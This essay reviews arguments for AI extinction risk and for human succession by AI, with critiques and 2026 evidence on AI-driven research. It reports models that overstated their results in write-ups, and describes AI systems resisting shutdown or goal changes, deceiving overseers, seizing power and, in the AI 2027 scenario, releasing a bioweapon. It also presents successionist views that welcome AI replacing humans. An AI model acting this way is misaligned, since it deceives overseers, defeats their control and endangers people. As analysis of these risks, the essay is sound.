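# Critiques of AI extinction warnings and of the case for human succession

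## What do extinction warnings and succession doctrines claim?

Extinction warnings are claims that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all humans or permanently strip them of control. Philosophers, computer scientists and the heads of several AI companies have made them. A smaller number of writers and engineers, called successionists, think that succession, the replacement of humans by AI as the beings that shape the future, would be acceptable, or even good.

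Successionists and researchers who warn of extinction usually agree that machines can surpass us and that the change would be permanent. They disagree about whether it would be a loss. A criticism of one position may therefore also apply to the other, depending on which part of the reasoning the critic attacks.

### The argument for extinction

One of the fullest recent statements comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *The Problem*, which went online in 2025, is long and has its own order, but the argument that it shares with most other warnings comes down to five premises:

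1. AI can surpass the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. An AI that does so is a superintelligence.
2. It may do so fast, because AI can speed up the work of improving AI.
3. Its goals may not match ours.
4. Most goals give a capable system reason to seek power, resources and its own survival.
5. Humans could not stop it.

If all five premises hold, building a superintelligence could end in everyone's death or permanent disempowerment. Someone may accept every premise as a possibility and still think disaster unlikely. MIRI makes the stronger claim that each step is the default, and its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments step in aggressively and soon. (People in the field call such a personal estimate of AI catastrophe a P(doom).) An objection that refutes MIRI's claim may not refute the more cautious claim that disaster is possible.

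The argument that AI could surpass human ability draws on hardware and precedent. MIRI points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that the width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain, while nothing similar limits a data centre. In three days, AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to being able to beat any human. This result is a good reason to doubt that human ability is a natural limit, but it is weaker evidence of how machines will perform outside games, where the rules change and there is no score.

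Speed comes from a feedback loop called the intelligence explosion. AI can do AI research, so better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, estimates this speedup. Its first superhuman programmer speeds up AI research fourfold, its first superhuman researcher 25-fold, and its full superintelligence 2,000-fold. The actual speedup in 2026 was at the low end of this scale. In the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast. His evidence ranged from a measured gain of 4 to 20 percent, which the evaluators who measured it thought was too low, to a fourfold gain in a survey of Anthropic's own staff.

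The argument does not depend entirely on an intelligence explosion, since a machine that took thirty years to surpass us would still have surpassed us. But engineers mostly learn by failing and trying again. Thirty years would give them many attempts, while MIRI fears that a fast jump would give them only one.

The warnings rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom for their claims about goals. Bostrom (2012) formulated the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and everything else it does is a means. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, adds that Bostrom assumes programmers could make such goals stable and overwhelming in a machine.

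Bostrom's plainest example is an AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. More intelligence would make it better at counting without making it notice that counting sand is a waste of a mind. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the objection that a truly wise being would know better does not refute him. Even if there are moral truths that move anyone who grasps them, a machine could plan superbly without ever grasping them.

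The thesis is weaker than many of its users suppose, because it establishes only that a brilliant sand-counter is possible. To show that someone is likely to build one, the warnings also depend on a claim about alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. According to MIRI, engineers make a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts a neural network until its behaviour scores well. They don't write its goals, it says, and they can't read off what the network has come to pursue. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected for the spread of genes and produced creatures with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste tracked good food until people invented junk food. On this view, training will leave AI with similar stand-ins for what its makers wanted, and the two will diverge as the AI gets smarter. The argument relies heavily on this analogy,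 and MIRI itself grants that deep learning searches far less randomly than natural selection does.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to seek power, resources and its own survival. Bostrom gives the example of tax returns. Nobody has a drive to file one, but people with very different plans do, because the trouble they would otherwise get into would spoil almost any plan. Similarly, the sand-counter has reason to avoid being turned off, even if it doesn't value its own existence, because it couldn't finish counting. It also has reason to stop people from changing its goal, and to acquire whatever machinery speeds up the count. Bostrom hedges this claim more than his popularisers do. He writes of what "many" agents are "likely" to pursue, and he lists exceptions, such as an agent that rewrites its own goals so that others will trust it to keep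 a bargain.

All this assumes a system that pursues goals persistently, and a chatbot that answers a question and stops is not obviously such a system. MIRI replies that any system able to finish long tasks in a messy world must keep finding ways around obstacles, including people who try to interfere. It says the system needn't be malicious or conscious to do this, just as the chess program Stockfish takes pieces because that helps it win, not because it dislikes them.

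MIRI argues that humans could not stop such an AI. It asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do, and so get through nearly two hundred years of thought each week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to need fewer experiments, hide their strength, and try several plans at once. It also thinks humans could not count on trade for protection. Some economists take comfort that even a superior party gains by trading with a weaker one, but MIRI replies that the stronger party may gain more by taking over, just as humans did not keep trading with horses once they had cars.

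*AI 2027* describes a less exotic path to extinction. The US government deploys a deceptive AI throughout the military because China is only months behind. The AI directs a rapid build-up of robots and releases a bioweapon once there are enough of them to replace people. Humans lose to superior technology in MIRI's story, but in *AI 2027* they hand over most of their power before the attack. Better defences would help in MIRI's scenario, while the *AI 2027* scenario calls for restraint in giving AI access, which is a political problem as much as a technical one.

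### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The first two premises are sixty years old. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, put them together in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity could also outdo us at designing machines, and so could design a better one. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not explore that condition far, but most of the later literature is about it. He also thought that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the brain, or of thought. If MIRI is right, he was wrong about this, because MIRI's main complaint about today's AI is that its makers obtained the ability without the understanding.

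Bostrom supplied the part about goals. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways the world could end, giving the example of a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator. He published the two theses about intelligence and goals in 2012, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) made them famous. El Louadi's sceptical review, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), traces the warnings of 2025 back to this "Good-Bostrom chain", and he is plainly right about where the ideas came from.

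The best-known warning is a single sentence with no supporting argument. In it, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, asked the world in May 2023 to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The list is good evidence that many experts take the danger seriously, but poor evidence that they share the five premises, because someone could sign while worrying mainly about terrorists with AI-designed viruses.

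Two works then made the warning more specific in 2025. *AI 2027* gave it a timeline, though Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* acknowledged at the launch that Kokotajlo's own median date for the intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that the outcome in its title is nearly certain. The book became a bestseller with admirers from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

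### Whose existence is at risk?

Writers on all sides describe these dangers as existential risks. Bostrom's 2002 definition of the term covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and does not mention humans. An AI that killed everyone and went on to settle the galaxy would be intelligent and would come from Earth. A reader made this point in an online discussion of a later paper, *Bostrom, "Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity"*, and another replied that such an AI might not count as "life".

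In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom counts a superintelligence that annihilates humankind as an existential disaster. But if the machine is itself intelligent life, then intelligent life survives, and the outcome is a disaster only under the second half of his definition, which concerns wasted potential. Machines that filled the galaxy and only counted sand would waste that potential, but machines with rich and happy lives might not. A successionist can therefore accept Bostrom's definition word for word and deny that succession is a catastrophe.

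Bostrom's list of existential disasters also includes "crunches", in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity". By this definition, a future in which people remain contented and unaltered for ever is a disaster. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) was an early objection to the definition. Émile Torres later coined the term "pro-extinctionism" for views that welcome or accept the disappearance of the human species. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru also coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven related movements, from transhumanism to longtermism.

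Current usage also covers much more than death. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, either of which could leave billions of people alive.

### Four different futures

Four outcomes hide behind phrases like "the end of humanity", and much of the quarrel comes from mixing them up.

Extinction warnings describe humans dying out against their will. Succession doctrines describe an outcome that may look the same, with machines everywhere and no people left, but their supporters welcome it, typically because they think the successors would matter as much as we do or more. They may call a preference for humans speciesism, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. Their approval is not other people's consent, so for everyone who wanted to live, the replacement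 would still be the outcome in the warnings.

Handover means giving AI lasting control over society while humans go on living. Connor Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), describes its supporters as wanting an all-powerful AI to have ultimate control over the direction of our species. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects the view, but Williams doubts his sincerity. Fear of extinction can push people towards handover. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a big AI company who did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but thought it "much better than what I actually fear most", which was that everyone might die. The happier ending of *AI 2027* resembles a handover but isn't one, because the AI obeys a small committee of executives and officials.

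Transhumanists think people should use technology to change themselves radically, and they hope humans will gradually become posthuman. This change would not require anyone to die or surrender. After enough generations, there might be no one left whom we would recognise as human. Whether humanity would then have gone extinct or grown up depends on what one thinks a human is.

An argument that superintelligence is impossible would rule out an AI takeover, a machine successor and an AI ruler, but not the implants and gene editing that transhumanists favor. An argument that alignment is easy weakens the extinction warning but makes handing control to AI more attractive.

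### Who stands where

Views about when superhuman AI will arrive do not correspond closely to views about succession. MIRI would be "moderately surprised" if superhuman AI were still two decades away, and it wants a worldwide halt. Kokotajlo's forecasts have shifted in both directions. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had revised his date for superintelligence to 2034. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from his organisation, the AI Futures Project, then moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In his 2026 interview with Rodriguez and Cox of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he thought superintelligence was only a few years away. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that governments delay superintelligence by a decade.

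Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. In his talk *AI Succession* (2023), he urged people to prepare for succession and not to fear it. The economist Robin Hanson is as relaxed about succession, and in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) he treated AIs as humanity's descendants. In *The Age of Em* (2016), however, he estimated that AI research at its past pace would need two to four centuries to match human abilities.

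Doubters who oppose succession are harder to document, since people who think superintelligence is a fantasy seldom say whether it should replace humanity. El Louadi doubts that superintelligence is near, based on evidence up to November 2025, but his concern is surveillance and concentrated power. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier comes closer to opposing succession. In *There Is No A.I.* (2023), he argued that AI is a tool and not a creature, which implies that it cannot be humanity's successor.

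| | Opposes succession | Would accept succession |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks superintelligence is near** | Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI; Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project | Sutton, in *AI Succession*; reluctantly, and only as handover, the employee whom Teslo quotes |
| **Doubts that it is near, or coming at all** | Lanier, by implication, in *There Is No A.I.* | Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, and *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* |

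## Is superintelligence a sound idea?

The first two premises of the extinction argument are that AI can surpass us and that it may do so fast. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch accepts the first and rejects the second. In a conversation that Joseph Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he reasoned that a universal Turing machine, the idealised general-purpose computer, can carry out any computation that any physical object can. A brain is a physical object, so some program must exist that does what a brain does.

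The psychologist Steven Pinker granted this in theory, but he and Deutsch agreed that it settles little about engineering, since a universal computer starts out knowing almost nothing. Deutsch added that, by the same theorem, no mind can compute what a universal machine cannot. But a machine that had only our kinds of thoughts, ten thousand times faster, would be enough for the scenario that MIRI fears.

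### Pinker and Alexander, September to November 2026

Pinker, who teaches at Harvard, has doubted AI extinction scenarios in print since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*. On September 20, 2026, Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate.

Pinker declined the challenge six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), on the grounds that debates before a voting audience "are a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He apologised for any offence, stood by his view that most of the extinction scenarios are preposterous, and laid out four arguments.

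Pinker argues that people who warn of extinction misunderstand intelligence. He thinks they treat it as an amount of power, on a scale running from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and then to a superintelligence that knows everything. He regards any intelligent system as "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems but not others". Such a system also needs knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observing and experimenting.

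He had explained this at more length to Deutsch. In Walker's recording, he called intelligence "a gadget" and said he saw no more need for one system that does everything than for one machine that flies across the Atlantic and performs brain surgery. Finding out whether a treatment works requires a trial, and trials take time, so he expected the gathering of knowledge to hold back any runaway improvement.

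Alexander (2026) replied on October 6, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that he needed no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6, one of OpenAI's language models, is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He conceded that the improvement must level off eventually, but saw no good reason to expect this to happen just below human ability.

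Alexander then reviewed Pinker's past predictions about AI. In 2022 the two had joined several other scholars in a long argument about whether larger language models would be smarter. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. Alexander predicted that later models would not have such problems, and by his account Pinker guessed that they would. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models at the time could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By the time Alexander wrote his letter, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize.

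Pinker (2026) replied on November 23 with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opened with the extinction ending of *AI 2027* and observed that 2027, which its authors had called the most likely year, was about six weeks away. He did not change his position on intelligence. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, the scholar Hollis Robbins (2026) judged the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. She gave Pinker the point for treating intelligence as, in her words, "a mechanism, not an elixir", but took half of it back because he needed fifty pages. She also asked Alexander the question that matters most here: smarter at what?

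### Does intelligence come in amounts?

Alexander would expect a superintelligence to excel at nearly everything, because abilities rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared factor *g*. Alexander cites studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds. He says the same of AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in these skills.

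This is good evidence against the idea that each skill needs its own mechanism, but weaker evidence that intelligence is a single thing that grows. Each new generation of models had more computing power and data than the last, and its makers wanted it to be better at everything. Similarly, a car company that spends more on each model will produce cars that are faster, quieter and safer, but that would not show that cars have a single underlying quality that will keep rising.

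Measuring AI progress is also a problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that a claim such as "AI is improving exponentially" needs a scale on which every step is an equal improvement, just as every degree Celsius is an equal rise in temperature. No such scale exists for AI. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but a small rise in score may mean a huge gain in usefulness or almost none. In Alex Arnold's interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane goes further and calls the idea of intelligence itself problematic.

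Lewis's point weakens many graphs, but it affects the extinction argument much less, because that argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. A system that beat every human at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons research would be dangerous even if these were four unrelated skills and it were hopeless at everyday tasks. Pinker's description of intelligence could therefore be entirely right and still give little protection, unless there were some ability that an AI needed to take power and could not acquire.

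Pinker does have a candidate, which is knowledge that comes only from experiment. But humans need experiments too, and we still dominate chimpanzees. MIRI claims only that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments than we do, not that it would be omniscient. How many fewer is a serious question, and neither Pinker nor Alexander gives a number in his letter.

### Newport and Vallor

The computer scientist Cal Newport objects to the idea on engineering grounds. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) responds to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that the AI they were building could kill billions of people. Newport argues that nobody has any idea how to create a superintelligence, that it may not be possible, and that if it is, it would require many more technical innovations. He says that making large language models (LLMs) bigger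 "won't be nearly enough", and he dismisses the hope that models will work out the rest by improving themselves as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

Newport is right that nobody can write down a design for a superintelligence. But nobody could have written down a design for a program that passes law exams or finds flaws in web browsers, either. Companies got such programs by training bigger networks and seeing what came out. MIRI, too, complains that the builders don't understand the result. And if we don't know how to build a superintelligence, we also don't know how many innovations away it is, so Newport's "many" is a guess. The idea of self-improvement is sixty years old, but it could still come true, and people can now measure whether that is happening.

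In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objects to the word "superhuman". She describes a conference in September 2023 where she asked Yoshua Bengio, who had signed that year's extinction statement, how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or the capacity for conscious self-reflection becomes superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She argues that people who speak this way have quietly redefined intelligence as the output of tasks, which excludes from the comparison whatever humans do that is not a task. She thinks this habit makes us value our own agency less.

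This criticism seems fair as a comment on language, since the usual definition of superintelligence compares performance and leaves out feeling and conscience. But the people who warn of extinction can accept all of it, because a machine that is "dark inside", as Vallor puts it, could still take control of a power grid. Vallor does not deny that AI is dangerous, and she agrees with Bengio that there is an urgent need to govern it.

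Her argument weakens the case for succession more than it weakens the extinction warnings. Successionists who say AI should inherit the future because it will be *more* than human must mean something besides faster and more accurate. If machines aren't conscious, a future that belongs to them is empty, whatever they achieve. Defenders of succession therefore need a theory of machine minds, but people who fear extinction can make their case without one.

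### Thorstad against the explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Without claiming that this is impossible, he argues that it would take a long run of accelerating growth, that such runs are rare, and that people who predict one need unusually strong evidence.

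Thorstad then gives reasons to expect the growth to slow. Good ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. He draws on the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who showed that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Bottlenecks are the next difficulty, because a process with several necessary steps can go no faster than its slowest step allows. If programming takes up half of an AI researcher's time and an AI does it instantly, research goes twice as fast. Further improvements in programming could not speed it up any more, because the other half of the work remains.

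Computing also faces physical limits. Transistors cannot keep shrinking once they are a few atoms wide, and computers need electricity, cooling and factories. Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in what computers can do. Chess programs, for instance, gained rating points at a roughly constant rate while their hardware improved exponentially.

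In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea of an intelligence explosion with a premise he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that holds at every step, the explosion follows. Thorstad replies that his evidence calls this into question, and that Chalmers gives too little reason to believe it.

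A small calculation shows how much depends on the premise. Suppose a human-level AI researcher has a score of 100, and its first round of self-improvement raises that by 20 percent. In one case, every later round also adds 20 percent. In the other, ideas get harder to find, so each later round adds half the percentage of the one before, first 10 percent, then 5, and so on.

| Round | Every round adds 20% | Each gain is half the last |
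|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 144 | 132 |
| 3 | 173 | 139 |
| 5 | 249 | 144 |
| 10 | 619 | 146 |
| 20 | 3,834 | 146 |

After one round nobody could tell the two cases apart. After twenty, the first AI is 38 times as good as it was, and the second has been stuck just under 146 for a long time. Completing each round in one second would bring the second AI to that ceiling sooner but wouldn't raise it.

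Halving is a harsh assumption, however, and a fairer test compares how quickly the work grows with how quickly the researcher speeds up. Suppose that the first doubling of AI ability takes twelve months, and that each doubling also makes research twice as fast. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then 6.75, and an unlimited number would fit into four years, though in reality physical limits would stop them. If each takes three times as much work as the last, they take 12 months, then 18, then 27, and the fifth takes about five years. The explosion happens only if the work for each doubling grows by a factor of less than two, because research speed doubles each time.

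This makes Thorstad's best-known figure look less helpful to him. The chip industry increased its number of researchers eighteenfold, but over roughly twenty doublings, which comes to about 15 percent more work per doubling, far below the dividing line. If ideas in AI got harder to find at the same rate, the explosion would still go ahead, provided that an AI twice as good does research twice as fast. I.J. Good and Chalmers assume something like this, but the chess programs are a reason to doubt it, and Lewis would add that nobody knows what "twice as good" means.

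### Waiting for experiments

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tries to quantify Pinker's point about experiments. He models discovery as a search through a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction *r* are worth testing. An agent with intelligence β picks a good hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random, so its chance of testing a good one is β + (1 − β)*r*. Every test takes the same time, however intelligent the agent is.

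If half of all hypotheses are good, an ordinary researcher with an intelligence score of β = 0.1 picks a good one 55 percent of the time, and a perfect researcher, with β = 1, makes discoveries only 1.8 times as fast. If one in a hundred is good, the perfect researcher is about nine times as fast. The advantage can never exceed tenfold, the ratio of the two scores. In Luuk's simulations, even the perfect agent needed 902 units of time to finish its discoveries when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, compared with 9.4 when they were quick, as on a computer.

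The cap depends heavily on the choice of 0.1. If human scientists score 0.001 on this scale, the cap is a thousandfold, and we can't tell from the model which figure is right. A clever agent might also design one experiment that replaces fifty, which the model rules out by treating intelligence as choosing among hypotheses that already exist. The distinction between the laboratory and the computer does seem solid, because no amount of thought makes cells divide faster.

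That gap protects us less than it might, because AI research happens mostly on computers, and Luuk treats purely digital fields as the exception to his argument. An AI that improves AI has to wait for training runs and pay for chips, but it doesn't have to wait for patients to recover. Deutsch thought runaway improvement was among the least plausible parts of the extinction story because better hardware needs experiments. He is right about hardware, but better software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion for a while before chip production limited it.

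### The record by December 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It uses a large set of tasks, mostly in software. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The doubling time from 2019 onwards had been about seven months, so growth has sped up. If the diminishing returns in the table apply to AI, they have not yet appeared in this measure.

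The same update found much less progress on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, had similarly found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, which companies can train for because a computer can mark the work.

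On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproved since 1859. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. It is no longer reasonable to say that language models can only rearrange what people have already worked out. But a human steered the early part of the work, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it immediately. Pinker's theory allows for this kind of success, even if he didn't predict it.

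An intelligence explosion depends on AI's ability to do AI research. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the jobs that involved watching over a training run but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had announced that the company had an automated "research intern", but warned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not keep pace with such figures. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, it added.

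Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and that the models had not seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence about invention. Of the year's results, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI will soon take over research, though it comes from a single task and both models now have successors.

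A different kind of evidence points the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the whole feedback loop at one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the assessment's main finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase and saw no strong diminishing returns. This is a bigger claim than Kokotajlo's estimate, earlier in 2026, that AI made programmers about twice as fast, because programming is only one part of AI R&D.

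The finding calls for caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. The pace also comes from an index of benchmark scores, so Lewis's objection applies in full. Progress that is "twice as fast" on such an index may be more or less than twice as fast in reality. Still, outsiders with unusual access looked for the slowdown that Thorstad predicts and did not find it.

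The *AI 2027* forecasters responded at once. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR is right, AI's contribution is five months ahead of their scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 percent chance of reaching it before 2029. Forecasts that move this far in three months, largely because of one heavily redacted report, deserve some suspicion.

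### Which sceptical claims have held up?

People who predicted that AI would soon stall have a poor record. Pinker's guess about GPT-4 failed, and so did his doubt about exponential improvement, at least on the measure that METR uses. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls that in 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025. Robin Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries now looks very hard to defend. Each of them saw something that the models of the time could not do and expected it to stay difficult.

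Pinker's claim that ability is uneven has held up much better. He described mechanisms that are good at some problems and bad at others, and a system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis but cannot design a useful test of AI fits that description. Alexander can reply that the weak spots keep changing, and that the trophy problem was once one of them. He may be right, but judgement is harder to train than mathematics because nobody can mark it automatically. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

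So far, no evidence supports the most extreme picture of an intelligence explosion. Luuk quotes Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff as one that happens over "minutes, hours, or days", and Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that once self-improvement passes a critical point, it reaches superintelligence in weeks or less. AI now does a good deal of AI research, and after a year of this, METR found that the pace had doubled. Yudkowsky could answer that the critical point still lies ahead, and no evidence from before that point can prove him wrong. But people are getting more time to watch and react than those passages suggest, which is directly relevant to MIRI's fear that we will have only one attempt.

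Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent, and he thinks the best objections concern speed and scale. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier, and social change more gradual (partly because people take time to adopt any technology), but they do not show that AI will lead to a different outcome. That seems right for Pinker's argument about experiments and Thorstad's about growth, and it limits their force against the case for succession. Hanson was comfortable with machine descendants when he thought they were centuries away, so a slower timetable gives him no reason to change his mind.

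Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks may soon get a proper test. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman one before that. If a company had such a system and its models still improved at about today's pace, that would be the strongest evidence yet that Thorstad is right.

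## Why would a capable AI act against people?

A superintelligence would be a threat only if it had a reason to harm people. The extinction argument derives that reason from two premises, that an AI's goals may not match ours and that power is useful for achieving most goals. Critics were disputing both premises before there were any AI agents to observe. Since July 2026, there has also been a large incident to check them against.

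### Pinker on motives

Pinker's 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* argues that takeover stories confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, which leaves the goal itself unspecified. In humans, reasoning comes with a desire to beat rivals and pile up resources because our brains evolved through natural selection, which is a competition. Engineers need not add those desires to a reasoning machine. John Brockman, who edited the book containing the essay, quotes Pinker's sharper complaint that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

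This is a good objection to films about robot uprisings, but it does little damage to Bostrom's argument, which uses the example of an AI that counts grains of sand and has no wish to dominate anybody. Pinker's remark that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" is close to the orthogonality thesis. To refute the warnings, he would have to show that a machine with no desire for power would also have no use for it, and the psychology of male primates can't settle that. A company has no biological drive to dominate, but it will still buy a rival's supplier if that helps it meet its targets.

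The same point is a bigger problem for people who welcome machine successors because they will be so intelligent. If intelligence doesn't bring any goals with it, being intelligent won't give those successors good goals.

Pinker separately criticizes stories about machines that do harm by taking orders literally, such as an AI that floods a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls these stories self-refuting because the machine must be brilliant enough to rewire brains but too dim to understand a simple request, when reading a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence. This criticism applies fairly to some of the older examples, and language models now understand such requests. But the modern worry is that an AI could understand what people want and still do something else, as a con man does, and researchers can look for that behavior directly.

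### One word, two meanings?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), think the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that AI will surpass us and escape our control depends on *general* intelligence, the sort that people have, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. But the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal depends on *instrumental* intelligence, which is only skill at reaching a goal that somebody has already fixed.

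The two premises then can't be combined, because each relies on a different meaning of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon see no reason to expect a machine with only instrumental intelligence to surpass us in every area, or one with general intelligence to keep pursuing a silly goal. They add that badly designed instrumental AI could still do very serious damage.

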